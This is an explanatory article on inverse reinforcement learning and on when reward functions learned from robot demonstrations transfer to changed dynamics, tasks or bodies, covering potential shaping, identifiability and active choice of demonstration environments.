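# Learning transferable reward functions from demonstrations and preferences in robotics

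## What it means for a learned reward to transfer

Reward learning methods derive a robot's objective from evidence instead of a finished formula. A person may demonstrate the task, say which of two attempts was better, or write a scoring rule that is only roughly right. An algorithm uses this evidence to infer a reward function, which is a rule that scores what the robot does, and the robot then learns by trial and error to get as high a score as it can. A learned reward transfers if training on it still produces the intended behaviour after a change in the weight of the objects, the arrangement of the room, the job, or the robot's own body.

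Transfer matters in practice for robot arms that push, pick up, place and open things, because an arm rarely works for long in exactly the conditions in which it was taught. But much of the theory comes from gridworlds (small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time), and many early experiments used simulated walking robots. It is often unclear how far those results hold for arms.

### The vocabulary, with a block on a table

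Suppose a simulated arm has to push a block to a mark on a table, with a low wall between the block and the mark. The *state* is everything that matters for what happens next, such as the arm's joint angles and the block's position and speed. An *action* is one command to the motors. The *dynamics* are how the state changes in response to an action, which depends on the table's friction, the block's mass, the wall's position and the arm's build. A *policy* is a rule that gives the arm's action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state.

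The reward function scores states, actions or transitions between states. Suppose the person who wants the block moved would give one point for every moment the block rests on the mark and subtract many points if anything broke. This is the true reward. On a bare table, the penalty for breakage never applies.

The *return* of a run is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. A reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one when γ = 0.9 and about nine tenths when γ = 0.99. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) defines the *value* of a policy as the expected return from following it. An optimal policy has the highest value that the dynamics allow, and reinforcement learning is the search for such a policy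 through interaction.

Three kinds of evidence about the true reward come up often. A *demonstration* is a record of states and actions, here of a skilled operator steering the arm so that the block goes round the wall and stops on the mark. A *preference* is a judgement between two behaviours. For example, someone watches two clips and picks the one where the block stops on the mark over the one where it stops a hand's width short. A *proxy reward* is a formula written by a designer that may differ from what the designer wants. "Minus the distance from block to mark" is a reasonable proxy on the bare table, but it leaves out breakage.

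Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) because ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a reward to behaviour.

### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

Behaviour cloning fits a policy directly to the operator's recordings by learning to predict the action the operator took in each state. It needs no reward and no trial and error. Its best-known weakness is that small mistakes take the robot into states the operator never visited, where the policy has no demonstrations to copy and makes larger mistakes.

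A cloned policy has a second weakness for transfer. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a policy as "tied to its training dynamics". The operator pushed the block with a certain force because the table had a certain friction, and on a slicker table the same commands may send the block past the mark. The operator's goal has not changed, however, and if the robot has learned it as a reward, it can work out a new way of pushing.

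The argument that a learned reward transfers better than a learned policy is old, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits it to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the survey's strong version, even slight changes in the environment are likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward stays as good as it was. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to drive across a city. A robot that copies the expert's turns has nothing to copy at a junction the expert never passed, but one that has learned that the expert favours fast roads with few stop signs can plan its own route.

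Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the argument in simulation with two tasks. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, and the experimenters moved the wall to block the old path. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled two front legs. A copied policy that had been near-optimal on the intact ant scored −58.8 on the damaged one and did not move forward. A new policy trained on the best of the learned rewards scored 130.3 by turning the ant to face its direction of travel and crawling on its hind legs. A policy trained on the true reward reached 315.5, however, and some of the other learned rewards did about as badly as the copied policy.

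Russell's claim is too strong as a general statement about policies. *RL-100* (2025) reports policies on real robots that kept working under changed conditions without retraining. One that pushed a T-shaped block kept a 100% success rate when the experimenters substantially changed the surface friction, and one that had learned to pour nuts succeeded 90% of the time with water. A policy that continually receives observations of the block can correct for an unexpected slide, so a change in friction does not necessarily make it fail.

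A learned reward is not always safer to transfer than a cloned policy. Villin and colleagues compared the two on small random problems with 20 states and 5 actions, measuring the worst loss of value over 1,000 sets of dynamics not used in training. Each method had 100 demonstrations. In one version of the experiment, the cloned policy lost 15.05 (in hundredths of a unit of value), a reward learned in a single environment lost 18.18, and a reward learned from demonstrations spread evenly over ten environments lost only 3.15. In a second version, where the ten environments differed from one another much less evenly, the cloned policy lost 20.01, the single-environment reward 24.36, and the ten-environment reward 19.59, so the advantage over copying nearly vanished. When all the dynamics were equivalent for the purpose of transfer, imitation remained competitive with reward learning. The case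 for learning a reward therefore depends on the target environment being different enough for copying to fail, and on the demonstrations being informative enough to identify the reward.

### What can change

The *source* is the setting in which the robot learns the reward, and the *target* is the changed setting in which it uses that reward. Five kinds of change matter for an arm.

| What changes | In the block-pushing example | What happens to the true reward |
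|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The table top becomes slicker | Nothing |
| Object layout | The wall moves across the old path, or a drinking glass now stands beside it | Nothing, but the glass brings the penalty for breakage into play for the first time |
| Goal or task | The mark moves, or the job is now to stack the block on another | It changes |
| Robot body | A longer arm with different joints replaces the old one | Nothing, provided it scores the block and not the joints |
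| Appearance | The lighting, the colour of the block or the camera angle is new | Nothing, but a reward computed from images receives different input |

The distinction between the first two rows is partly a matter of convention. Moving a wall changes where a given push leads, so mathematically it is a change of dynamics, and Villin and colleagues count even the starting positions of objects as part of the dynamics. The glass is a harder case than the wall because demonstrations on a bare table contain no evidence about glasses, so a reward that fits them perfectly may give the robot no reason to go around one.

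A new goal differs from the other changes because the old reward would be wrong even if the algorithm had recovered it exactly. Either only part of the reward can transfer, such as a penalty for the jerky motion the operator dislikes, or the reward has to take the goal as an input.

The discount factor γ can also change between source and target, which is easy to overlook because the physical setup may stay the same. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) allows both γ and the dynamics to differ. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a broad class of methods, there is no guarantee that a small difference in γ will do little harm, except in degenerate environments where the robot never has to choose between a small reward soon and a larger one later.

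Success on one kind of change is poor evidence of success on another. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats new environments, new tasks and new robot bodies as separate problems with separate remedies. The most direct figures come from *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, in which Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) sorted changes into 22 types and grouped these by whether they affect what the robot sees, the instruction it receives, the motion it must make, or some combination. They then tested real robots on 55 altered versions of four kitchen-sink tasks. Models that did well on one purely visual change tended to do well on others (an average correlation of 0.84), but the correlation between types of change from different groups was 0.02, effectively zero. These figures should be treated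 as rough, because the tests were of policies rather than rewards and covered only a handful of models. Still, it would be odd to assume that rewards transfer more predictably, so a reward's success after a change in friction is not yet evidence that it will work on a new arm.

### The transfer protocol and regret

The standard procedure for using a learned reward in a new setting has four steps:

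1. Learn the reward in the source, from demonstrations or other evidence.
2. Freeze it.
3. Train a new policy in the target to maximise the frozen reward, with no further demonstrations.
4. Score that policy by the true reward.

This differs from imitation in the third step. Hao and colleagues stress that the target stage does not try to reproduce what the expert did in the source, and the crawling ant shows that the robot may end up doing something the expert never did. They also question the second step, because freezing the reward passes any error from the source straight into the target. They propose solving for both settings together, which in their analysis removes the leading part of one such error but requires data from the target while the reward is still being learned. The four-step version, which is the retraining test when used as an experiment, keeps the two settings separate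 and so shows more clearly whether the reward itself carries over.

The number that comes out of the fourth step is the *regret*. Write r for the true reward, r̂ for the learned one, and π̂ for the policy that is optimal for r̂ in the target. Then

Regret(r̂) = V\*(r) − V^π̂(r),

where V\*(r) is the highest true value that any policy could reach in the target, and V^π̂(r) is the true value of the policy that the learned reward produced. If the best possible policy would earn 8 points on average and the one trained on r̂ earns 6, the regret is 2.

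This definition of regret does not include the score that π̂ earns under the learned reward r̂. A policy can score very well under r̂ and still have large regret because it sweeps the glass off the table. Regret can also be zero when r̂ assigns different values from r, for example when r̂ is twice r everywhere.

Regret is also specific to a target. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) therefore defines transfer relative to a set of dynamics: a reward is *ε-transferable* if its regret is at most ε under every member of the set. The definition allows a margin ε because exact transfer is unrealistic with a finite number of demonstrations. Requiring the bound to hold for every member is demanding, but it requires researchers to state which changes a claim of transfer covers.

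### The soft-optimal expert

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are related. Assuming that the expert always takes the best action is not enough to determine the reward. A reward that gives everything the same score makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration.

Most methods assume instead an expert who takes better actions more often, but not always. Formally, the expert maximises the expected sum of γᵗ(rₜ + τHₜ), where Hₜ is the entropy of the policy at step t, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, and the *temperature* τ > 0 sets how much that spread is worth. The optimal policy for this objective has a simple form:

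π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally, in the same soft sense, from then on. Such an expert is called entropy-regularised, or *soft-optimal*.

Suppose that pushing the block round the left end of the wall is worth 2 and pushing it round the right end is worth 1. With τ = 1, the expert goes left 73% of the time. With τ = 0.2 this rises to over 99%, and with a very large τ it is close to 50%. If the temperature is known, these proportions give information about how much better the left side is, which an expert who always went left could not supply. The empty reward no longer explains every behaviour, because it now predicts that the expert pushes at random. Each reward also has only one optimal policy, so "the policy that is optimal for r̂" in the definition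 of regret is unambiguous. Under this convention, the values in that definition usually include the entropy term too.

Some ambiguity remains even then. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an environment with two states in which the expert's actions do not affect which state comes next. An expert rewarded for being in the second state and one penalized for it both act at random, so a reward with its sign reversed fits the demonstrations perfectly. In a new environment where actions do affect the next state, a policy trained on that reward seeks out the wrong state. Less contrived environments leave a subtler ambiguity, known as potential shaping, in which bonuses for moving between states cancel out under the source dynamics but may not under others. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows more generally that, for a wide class of assumptions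 about the expert, demonstrations under one set of dynamics cannot guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies under another.

The soft-optimal expert may not accurately describe a person with a joystick. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour present it as a model of bounded rationality, and it allows for human error, unlike a model that assumes perfection. But people have habits, and their mistakes may not become rarer the more reward they lose by making them. Villin and colleagues assume the temperature is known, and show that if the temperature or the rest of the model is wrong, their guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed optimum.

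### Why researchers do this in simulation

Computing regret requires the true reward, which nobody has written down for a real tabletop task. In simulation, the experimenter can choose it. Fu and colleagues trained an artificial expert on a reward they chose, and gave the learning algorithm recordings of the expert's behaviour but not the reward. They then used the hidden reward to score the result.

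The dynamics are just as easy to control. According to Song and colleagues, simulation training commonly varies mass, friction, damping, textures, lighting and object positions, mostly to make policies more robust before they run on a real robot. For reward transfer, the same controls can produce target environments that each differ from the source in one known way, so that when the block ends up in the wrong place, researchers may be able to find out why.

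This convenience makes the tests less realistic. In the experiments of Villin and colleagues, the demonstrations come from exactly the soft-optimal policy that the method assumes, with a known temperature, but human operators don't follow such a policy exactly. Song and colleagues also note that policies trained in simulation can still fail on real robots when the simulated variation misses fine details of contact. This matters for block pushing, which depends on contact throughout.

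## Choosing the environments in which the expert demonstrates

A thousand demonstrations of an operator pushing the block to the mark on the same table are still consistent with many possible rewards. More recordings show more precisely how the operator behaves on that table, but rewards that explain this behaviour equally well can favour different actions on another one. Demonstrations on a second, different table can rule out some of these rewards. The choice of source environments therefore matters as well as the number of demonstrations, particularly when a skilled operator's time costs more than moving a wall or swapping a block.

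Most of the evidence on how to choose these environments comes from theorems about environments with finitely many states and from tests in gridworlds and small, randomly generated problems. A few experiments used simulated walking and swimming robots.

### What one environment leaves open

Suppose an observer has watched a soft-optimal expert for so long that the observer knows the expert's policy π exactly, and also knows the dynamics, the discount γ and the temperature τ. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the rewards consistent with this policy are exactly those of the form

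r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′) | s, a],

where s′ is the next state and v assigns a number to each state. Any numbers will do. Each choice of v gives a reward under which the observed policy is optimal, and v is then the value function for that reward.

In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, for example, the reward has 100 unknown values. The policy provides only 80 independent values, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 20 free numbers, one per state. One of them is harmless, since adding the same constant to every reward changes no decision, but the other 19 may matter. In a task that ends on success, the constant is harmless only if the robot keeps collecting it after the end. Otherwise, a positive constant rewards the robot for delaying success.

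The ambiguity arises because an expert may push left either for its own sake or to get somewhere good. Demonstrations reflect the sum of these two benefits, and in a single environment a given push always leads to the same places, so the demonstrations can't be used to tell the two apart.

### Potential shaping

If v₁ and v₂ both fit, the two rewards differ by γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where Φ, called the *potential*, is v₁ − v₂ or its negative. This difference is the discounted expected potential of the next state minus the potential of the current state. Adding such a term to a reward is called potential shaping, and *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studied it as a change that preserves the optimal policy.

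A short calculation shows why the extra reward makes no difference. Over a whole run it adds up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel, and the last remaining term shrinks to zero because of the discount. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, which depends only on the starting state, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, can make the optimal policy worse in some environment.

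The block example shows how this harmless term can become harmful. In a simplified version of the task, the arm earns one point when the block reaches the mark, and the run then ends. In the source, one push takes the block round the left end of the wall and a second takes it to the mark. With γ = 0.9, the true return is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Suppose the spot beyond the left end of the wall has a potential of 1 and every other state has a potential of 0. The shaped reward then gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 for "push left" at the start and 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 for the final push. The return is again 0.9, and no number of demonstrations on this table can distinguish the shaped reward from the true one.

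In the target environment, an obstacle closes the left end, and the block doesn't move when the arm pushes it that way. The right end is open, so the arm should go around that end. But the learned reward still gives 0.9 for "push left" at the start. An arm that pushes against the obstacle forever has a true return of zero, but under the learned reward it collects 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, which is more than the single reward of 1 at the goal.

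The result of Ng and colleagues holds under any dynamics when the learner computes the shaping term from the state that the block actually reached. The shaping term for a push against the obstacle would then be 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the arm would go right. But a reward stored as a score for each state and action still includes the shaping term for the old destination. Fu and colleagues identify this as the reason a reward that fits the source perfectly can fail under new dynamics.

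Storing the next state does not help when the discount changes. If the target uses γ′ instead of γ, the potential terms no longer cancel, and each later state sₜ adds γ′ᵗ⁻¹(γ − γ′)Φ(sₜ) to the return. The robot then has a spurious reason to seek out or avoid states with high potential.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

A reward that depends only on the state cannot favor an action such as "push left" for its own sake. Fu and colleagues prove that this restriction removes the ambiguity if the true reward also depends only on the state and the source dynamics meet a condition called *decomposability*. If IRL then finds a state-only reward that reproduces the expert's optimal policy in the source, this reward equals the true one plus a constant. It is therefore *disentangled* with respect to all dynamics, meaning that it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under any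 of them.

The decomposability condition holds if all states are linked to one another. Two states are linked if the robot can reach either one in a single step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The proof starts from the fact that the learned and true rewards can differ only by γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). Since neither reward depends on the action, this difference cannot either, so every action available in a state must lead to the same expected potential. If the dynamics are deterministic, all states the robot can reach in one step from a given state must have equal potential. In the block example, the spots beyond the left and right ends of the wall would need the same potential. Following these links from state to state shows that Φ is the same everywhere, so shaping only adds a constant to the reward.

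This condition does not always hold. Consider a gridworld coloured like a chessboard, in which the agent must move to an adjacent square at every step. Every move changes the colour of the agent's square, so no black square is linked to a white one in the sense the condition requires. With γ = 0.9, a learner could add 0.9 to the reward of every black square and subtract 1 from that of every white one, and the changes would cancel along any path. If the target environment lets the agent stand still, it can stay on a black square and collect an extra discounted reward of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Demonstrations in which the agent could stand still would have exposed the error.

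Random dynamics need a stronger condition, because equal *expected* potentials do not imply equal potentials. Cao and colleagues give an extreme example, an environment with only one action, which can lead from any state to any other. All states link, so decomposability holds, but the expert never makes a choice, so the demonstrations contain no information about the reward. Their corrected version requires either deterministic dynamics or, in each state, as many actions with linearly independent effects as there are possible next states. When this requirement is met, decomposability is both necessary and sufficient.

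Fu and colleagues also state the converse theorem that a reward disentangled under all dynamics must depend only on the state. In their counterexample, an agent chooses between a good state and a bad one. A shaped reward pays +1 for the action that leads to the good state and −1 for the other. When the experimenter swaps the two destinations, the agent keeps returning to the bad state. This argument works for rewards that depend on the state and action, but the theorem also covers rewards that depend on the next state. It is too strong for those rewards, because shaping computed from the actual next state is harmless under all dynamics as long as γ stays the same.

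Decomposability is hard to check in a large environment. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a condition on the rank of a matrix instead. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, averaged over the actions of the expert, and let I be the identity matrix. Their condition for transfer is

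rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states. The rank can't be higher, because each row of P sums to 1 and so each row of P − I sums to 0.

They then argue that the condition almost always holds in large environments, even when P is unknown. They draw each row of P from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which treats all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. Random matrix theory shows that, as the number of states grows, P − I has one singular value equal to 0 while all the others come close to 1, with high probability. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and small errors will not change it when those values are far from 0. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states matched this result. It still holds if obstacles rule out some transitions from a few states, though in a simulated maze the singular values moved away from 1 as the barriers widened.

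However, the rank condition does not guarantee transfer. It holds in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two-state environment, where actions have no effect and a reward with its sign reversed fits perfectly. The mistake is to average over the expert's actions, because only comparing actions can reveal what the expert wants. The proof also shows that Φ must be constant when the difference between the learned and true rewards is zero, but that difference is the quantity to be determined.

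The random matrices are also unlike a robot's dynamics. Under a flat Dirichlet distribution, any state can lead to any other in one step. A block on a table moves only a few millimetres per step, so nearly all entries of its transition matrix are zero. The random-matrix argument is therefore weak evidence that a reward learned on one table will transfer to another.

### When the true reward depends on actions

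The state-only remedy fails if the operator cares about something the state does not record, such as effort. Suppose a gentle push and a hard push both take the block to the same place, and the operator prefers the gentle one. Any state-only reward gives the two pushes equal value, so a soft-optimal expert would choose them equally often. It therefore cannot explain an operator who picks the gentle push three times out of four.

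This gives a test. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward fits the expert's policy if and only if some function v satisfies

τ[log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s)] = γ(E[v(s′) | s, a] − E[v(s′) | s, a₀])

for every state and action, where a₀ is any fixed action used for comparison. There are far more equations than unknowns, so an arbitrary policy will usually fail the test. When it does, they suggest choosing the v that comes closest in the least-squares sense, which keeps the dependence on actions small without pretending that it is absent.

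A learner restricted to a state-only reward may wrongly attribute the penalty for effort to particular states. If the operator avoids the far side of the table because reaching there strains the arm, the learner may assign low reward to the far side itself, and a stronger arm trained on this reward would avoid it unnecessarily. The restriction can also reduce performance without any transfer. In imitation tests by Fu and colleagues, it cut the score of the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, from 1839.8 to 891.9. A penalty for effort is one possible explanation, though the test did not isolate it.

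### Identification from two environments

Demonstrations under a second set of dynamics can resolve the ambiguity in the reward without restricting its form. In the block example, suppose the operator also demonstrates on the table with the left end closed. An expert maximizing the shaped reward would lean on the obstacle, but the operator goes around the right end, so the shaped reward no longer fits the demonstrations.

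In general, the formula for the rewards consistent with a policy must give the same answer in both environments:

τ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′) | s, a] = τ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′) | s, a].

The subscripts refer to the two environments. There is one equation for each state and action, and each state has two unknowns, its values v₁ and v₂. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 equations and 40 unknowns. Cao and colleagues show that if the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant.

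Their definition of "enough" is hard to check, but *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns it into a calculation. Let T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities under action a in the two environments. For each action, the blocks I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ are placed side by side, and the resulting rows for all the actions are stacked into one matrix. The two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, which is 39 in the example.

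Rolland and colleagues found that all 100 random pairs of environments, each with 18 states and 5 actions, passed the test. So did two versions of a 100-square gridworld that differed only in the probability of a move going astray, which was 0.4 in one and 0.2 in the other. In theory, changing only the discount can also be enough, but it is not obvious how to ask a human operator to discount the future at a different rate.

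The theorem requires both environments to have the same states and actions. It covers a slicker table, a heavier block or a moved wall, but does not apply directly to a new arm with different joints.

Some parts of a reward cannot be inferred no matter how many environments the expert demonstrates in. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state changes entirely by itself, such as a warning lamp on a timer. An operator who likes the lamp to be on behaves exactly like one who doesn't care, because neither can affect it. This does no harm as long as the robot cannot control the lamp in the target environment either.

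Transfer therefore does not require full identification of the reward. A reward can transfer to a particular target environment if watching the expert there would add no information about the reward beyond what the source environments already provide. Rolland and colleagues also give a rank condition for this, and illustrate it with a gridworld in which a randomly changing wind pushes the agent. Experts in four environments with different wind patterns did not fully determine the reward, and further experts provided no more information about it. Yet a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a wind pattern that none of the experts had faced.

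Prior knowledge of the reward's form can also help when demonstrations alone don't determine the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a similar rank test shows whether demonstrations from two experts determine the weights. In a 400-state economic model of a firm's investment decisions, the unrestricted reward failed the test, but a reward built from three known features passed. For a robot arm, the features could include effort, so this restriction is less severe than requiring the reward to depend only on the state.

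### How different the environments need to be

All these rank conditions assume that the observer knows the experts' policies exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, a pair of environments can pass the test and still leave the reward practically undetermined. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this by adding a second source environment to their two-state example. In the new source, one action in one state changes the next-state probabilities by a small amount β. The pair passes the rank test for any β above zero, but when β is small, the reward with its sign reversed explains both experts almost perfectly, and sampling error can hide the difference. In a target environment where actions control the next state, a policy trained on the reversed reward has a regret of about 4.81, with γ = 0.9.

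They replace the yes-or-no rank test with the angle between two subspaces. The shaping terms that don't change the expert's behavior under one set of dynamics form a subspace of the space of all rewards, like a line or plane through the origin. Demonstrations in each environment place the true reward on a shifted copy of that environment's subspace, so the reward must lie where the two copies meet. If they cross at a wide angle, a small error in the position of each moves the crossing point only slightly, but if they are nearly parallel, the same error can move it a long way.

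*Principal angles* extend the ordinary angle between two lines to subspaces with many dimensions. The smallest principal angle between two sets of dynamics is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The next smallest, θ₂, measures how well the pair pins down everything else. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if the learned reward makes both experts optimal to within ε̂, then its regret under *any* dynamics is at most

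ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)],

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. Shrinking θ₂ from 90 degrees to 10 makes this bound about 66 times larger.

The constants make the bound too loose to use as a forecast. With the usual entropy term, one factor is exponential in the largest reward divided by τ(1 − γ). For rewards of at most 1, with τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, that factor alone is e²⁰, or nearly half a billion. The bound is a worst case, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open how far it can be tightened. In practice, it is useful for judging which pairs of environments are better.

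Their gridworld experiment supports that use. Two experts faced winds of equal strength from different directions, and θ₂ increased with wind strength. Rewards learned under stronger winds transferred better, both to a new wind direction and to a windless grid where the actions' effects had been switched. But the experiment used between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each expert, far more than an operator could record for a robot arm.

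A companion theorem shows that a reward learned from a single source transfers to targets close to that source, meaning that the *largest* principal angle between the two is small. So two sources should differ from each other as much as possible, but a single source should resemble the target. A target with a slightly slicker table may be close enough, but one with a newly blocked path probably isn't, because the blockage completely changes where some actions lead.

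### One source and a known target

Hao and colleagues study the case where the operator can demonstrate in only one environment, the source, and the target environment is already known. They have demonstrations from the source and recorded transitions from the target, but no rewards from either.

Since one source leaves a free number for each state, they fix those numbers by assumption. They choose an *anchor*, a reference policy, and the user specifies its average one-step reward in every state in advance. For example, the user could specify that doing nothing always earns zero. This rules out the shaped reward in the block example, under which doing nothing beyond the left end of the wall would earn 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. But the anchor is an assumption about what the operator wants. If the operator dislikes idling more in some places than in others, this anchor gives the wrong reward, and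 more data will not correct it.

With the anchor in place, the remaining problem is statistical, and solving for both environments together helps. With a frozen reward, an error in the source equation shifts the target solution in proportion to the error's size. In the joint solution, the proportional part cancels, leaving a shift on the order of the error squared. Errors from the limited target data and from estimating the source dynamics affect both methods.

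The joint method also needs source data that cover the states and actions the target policy will use, which is a strong requirement when the target calls for a new route. Because the estimate depends on one target, the problem must be solved again for each new target. Hao and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of sepsis treatment, not on a robot.

### Choosing environments one at a time

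When the experimenter can rearrange the source environment, a learning algorithm can request each new demonstration where it would help most. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) assign a probability to each candidate reward function. For every available environment, they use these probabilities to find the policy with the lowest expected regret. They then ask the expert to demonstrate in the environment where this lowest expected regret is largest.

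One example has two candidate reward functions, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and γ = 0.9. In one maze, the same route is best under both, so the expected regret is zero. In another, the best routes differ. A policy that follows the likelier candidate earns nothing if the other is true, whereas the best policy would earn 0.9¹². The expected regret is 0.3 × 0.9¹², or about 0.085, so the expert demonstrates in the second maze.

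Choosing environments deliberately had mixed results compared with choosing them at random. On new test environments, rewards learned from deliberately chosen environments scored 71 in a continuous maze and 69 with a simulated swimming robot, against 53 in both for random choice. With two simulated running and hopping robots, random choice scored slightly higher, though within the margin of error. Learning from a single fixed environment usually did worse than either method. The swimmer was an exception in that behaviour cloning scored 130, nearly twice as much as the best learned reward.

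Villin and colleagues choose environments by a different rule, one that comes with a guarantee. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the expert is soft-optimal, and that the experimenter has a fixed list of environments. The method has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, the expert demonstrates in each environment in turn, round-robin fashion. The early estimate of the reward is too rough to show which environments are informative.
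2. The algorithm then estimates the weights. It looks for a reward under which the best policy in each environment would earn little more than the expert did.
3. For each environment, it calculates how strongly the optimal policy there would respond to a small change in the weights. If a change would alter the expert's behaviour, demonstrations can reveal it. If it would not, as with potential shaping, they can't.
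4. It compares this information with what earlier demonstrations have already supplied, and requests the next demonstration in the environment with the largest *information gain*.
5. It updates the estimate and repeats the last two steps until the budget runs out.

The information gain is a ratio. Suppose earlier demonstrations have supplied 10 units of information about the penalty for breakage and half a unit about the cost of effort. An environment that offers one more unit about breakage has a gain of 0.1, while one that offers a unit about effort has a gain of 2. In full, the gain is the largest such ratio over all combinations of the weights:

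g(P) = ‖H^(−1/2) H_P H^(−1/2)‖,

where H_P is the information available from environment P and H is the total so far. Villin and colleagues prove that, once the warm-up is long enough, the regret in any environment on the list is at most its information gain times a factor that is the same for all of them. The environment with the most left to teach is thus also the one where the current reward could do worst.

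This leads to a bound on the worst regret over the list. Ignoring logarithms, the bound is proportional to

d\* d / (number of demonstrations),

where d is the number of independent directions in the reward that the listed environments can reveal, and d\* is a related measure that also takes account of noise. Doubling the demonstrations roughly halves the bound. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. For round-robin selection, the corresponding bound has the number of environments in place of d, since it keeps returning to environments with nothing new to offer. The active rule therefore has the better guarantee when the list is long and many of its entries are redundant.

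For a target outside the list, the bound gains a second term, which measures how much the target depends on directions in the reward that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations do not shrink this term. For example, if none of the source tables has anything breakable on it, the algorithm cannot learn the penalty for breakage, whichever tables it chooses. Reducing the term requires a better list, which the experimenter still has to compile.

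One weakness is that the required length of the warm-up depends on the unknown true reward, and the amount of information needed grows with the fourth power of the number of steps in a run. In their experiments, Villin and colleagues simply used a third of the budget for the warm-up.

### Tests on random problems and mazes

Villin and colleagues tested the active rule on the same small random problems they used to compare reward learning with copying. The table compares it with the other methods by worst regret on unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100. In the "uniformly diverse" sets of source environments, every pair differed to a similar degree. In the "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some environments were similar to each other and others were outliers.

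| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL from a single environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning from a single environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active selection behaved much like round-robin when the environments were uniformly diverse, and made little difference. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, it cut regret by about a third by concentrating on environments that were either broadly representative or unlike all the others. The version without a warm-up, which the theorem does not cover, gave the best results.

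IRL from a single environment did worse than behaviour cloning in both columns, probably because the demonstrations left parts of the reward undetermined. A policy trained on such a reward can learn whatever behaviour those parts happen to favour, as with the arm that leans on the obstacle, while a cloned policy at least repeats something the expert did. These results suggest using behaviour cloning when demonstrations can be collected in only one environment and there are no good grounds for restricting the reward.

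The second experiment used 100 mazes, each with 49 squares, randomly placed walls and three goals of different value. Without a warm-up, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to reach the regret that round-robin reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. Villin and colleagues measured this regret only on the mazes available for training, so the fivefold reduction in demonstrations may not hold on new mazes.

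The algorithm often requested demonstrations in mazes that had no solution. When every goal is walled off, a soft-optimal expert wanders at random, which shows that no ordinary square is better than any other. A person would show this less reliably. An operator asked to push a block to an unreachable mark might stop or keep pushing it against the wall, and a learner that assumes a soft-optimal expert would misread either response as a preference.

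None of the experiments described here tested these methods on manipulation. Villin and colleagues have robot laboratories in mind, where an object's mass, friction or starting position is easy to change but a skilled operator's time is expensive. However, their calculations require a finite list of states and an optimal policy for every source environment, whereas a robot arm's joint angles and contact forces vary continuously. They suggest using the last layer of a neural network as the features, which would keep the information calculation small, but they leave this to future work.

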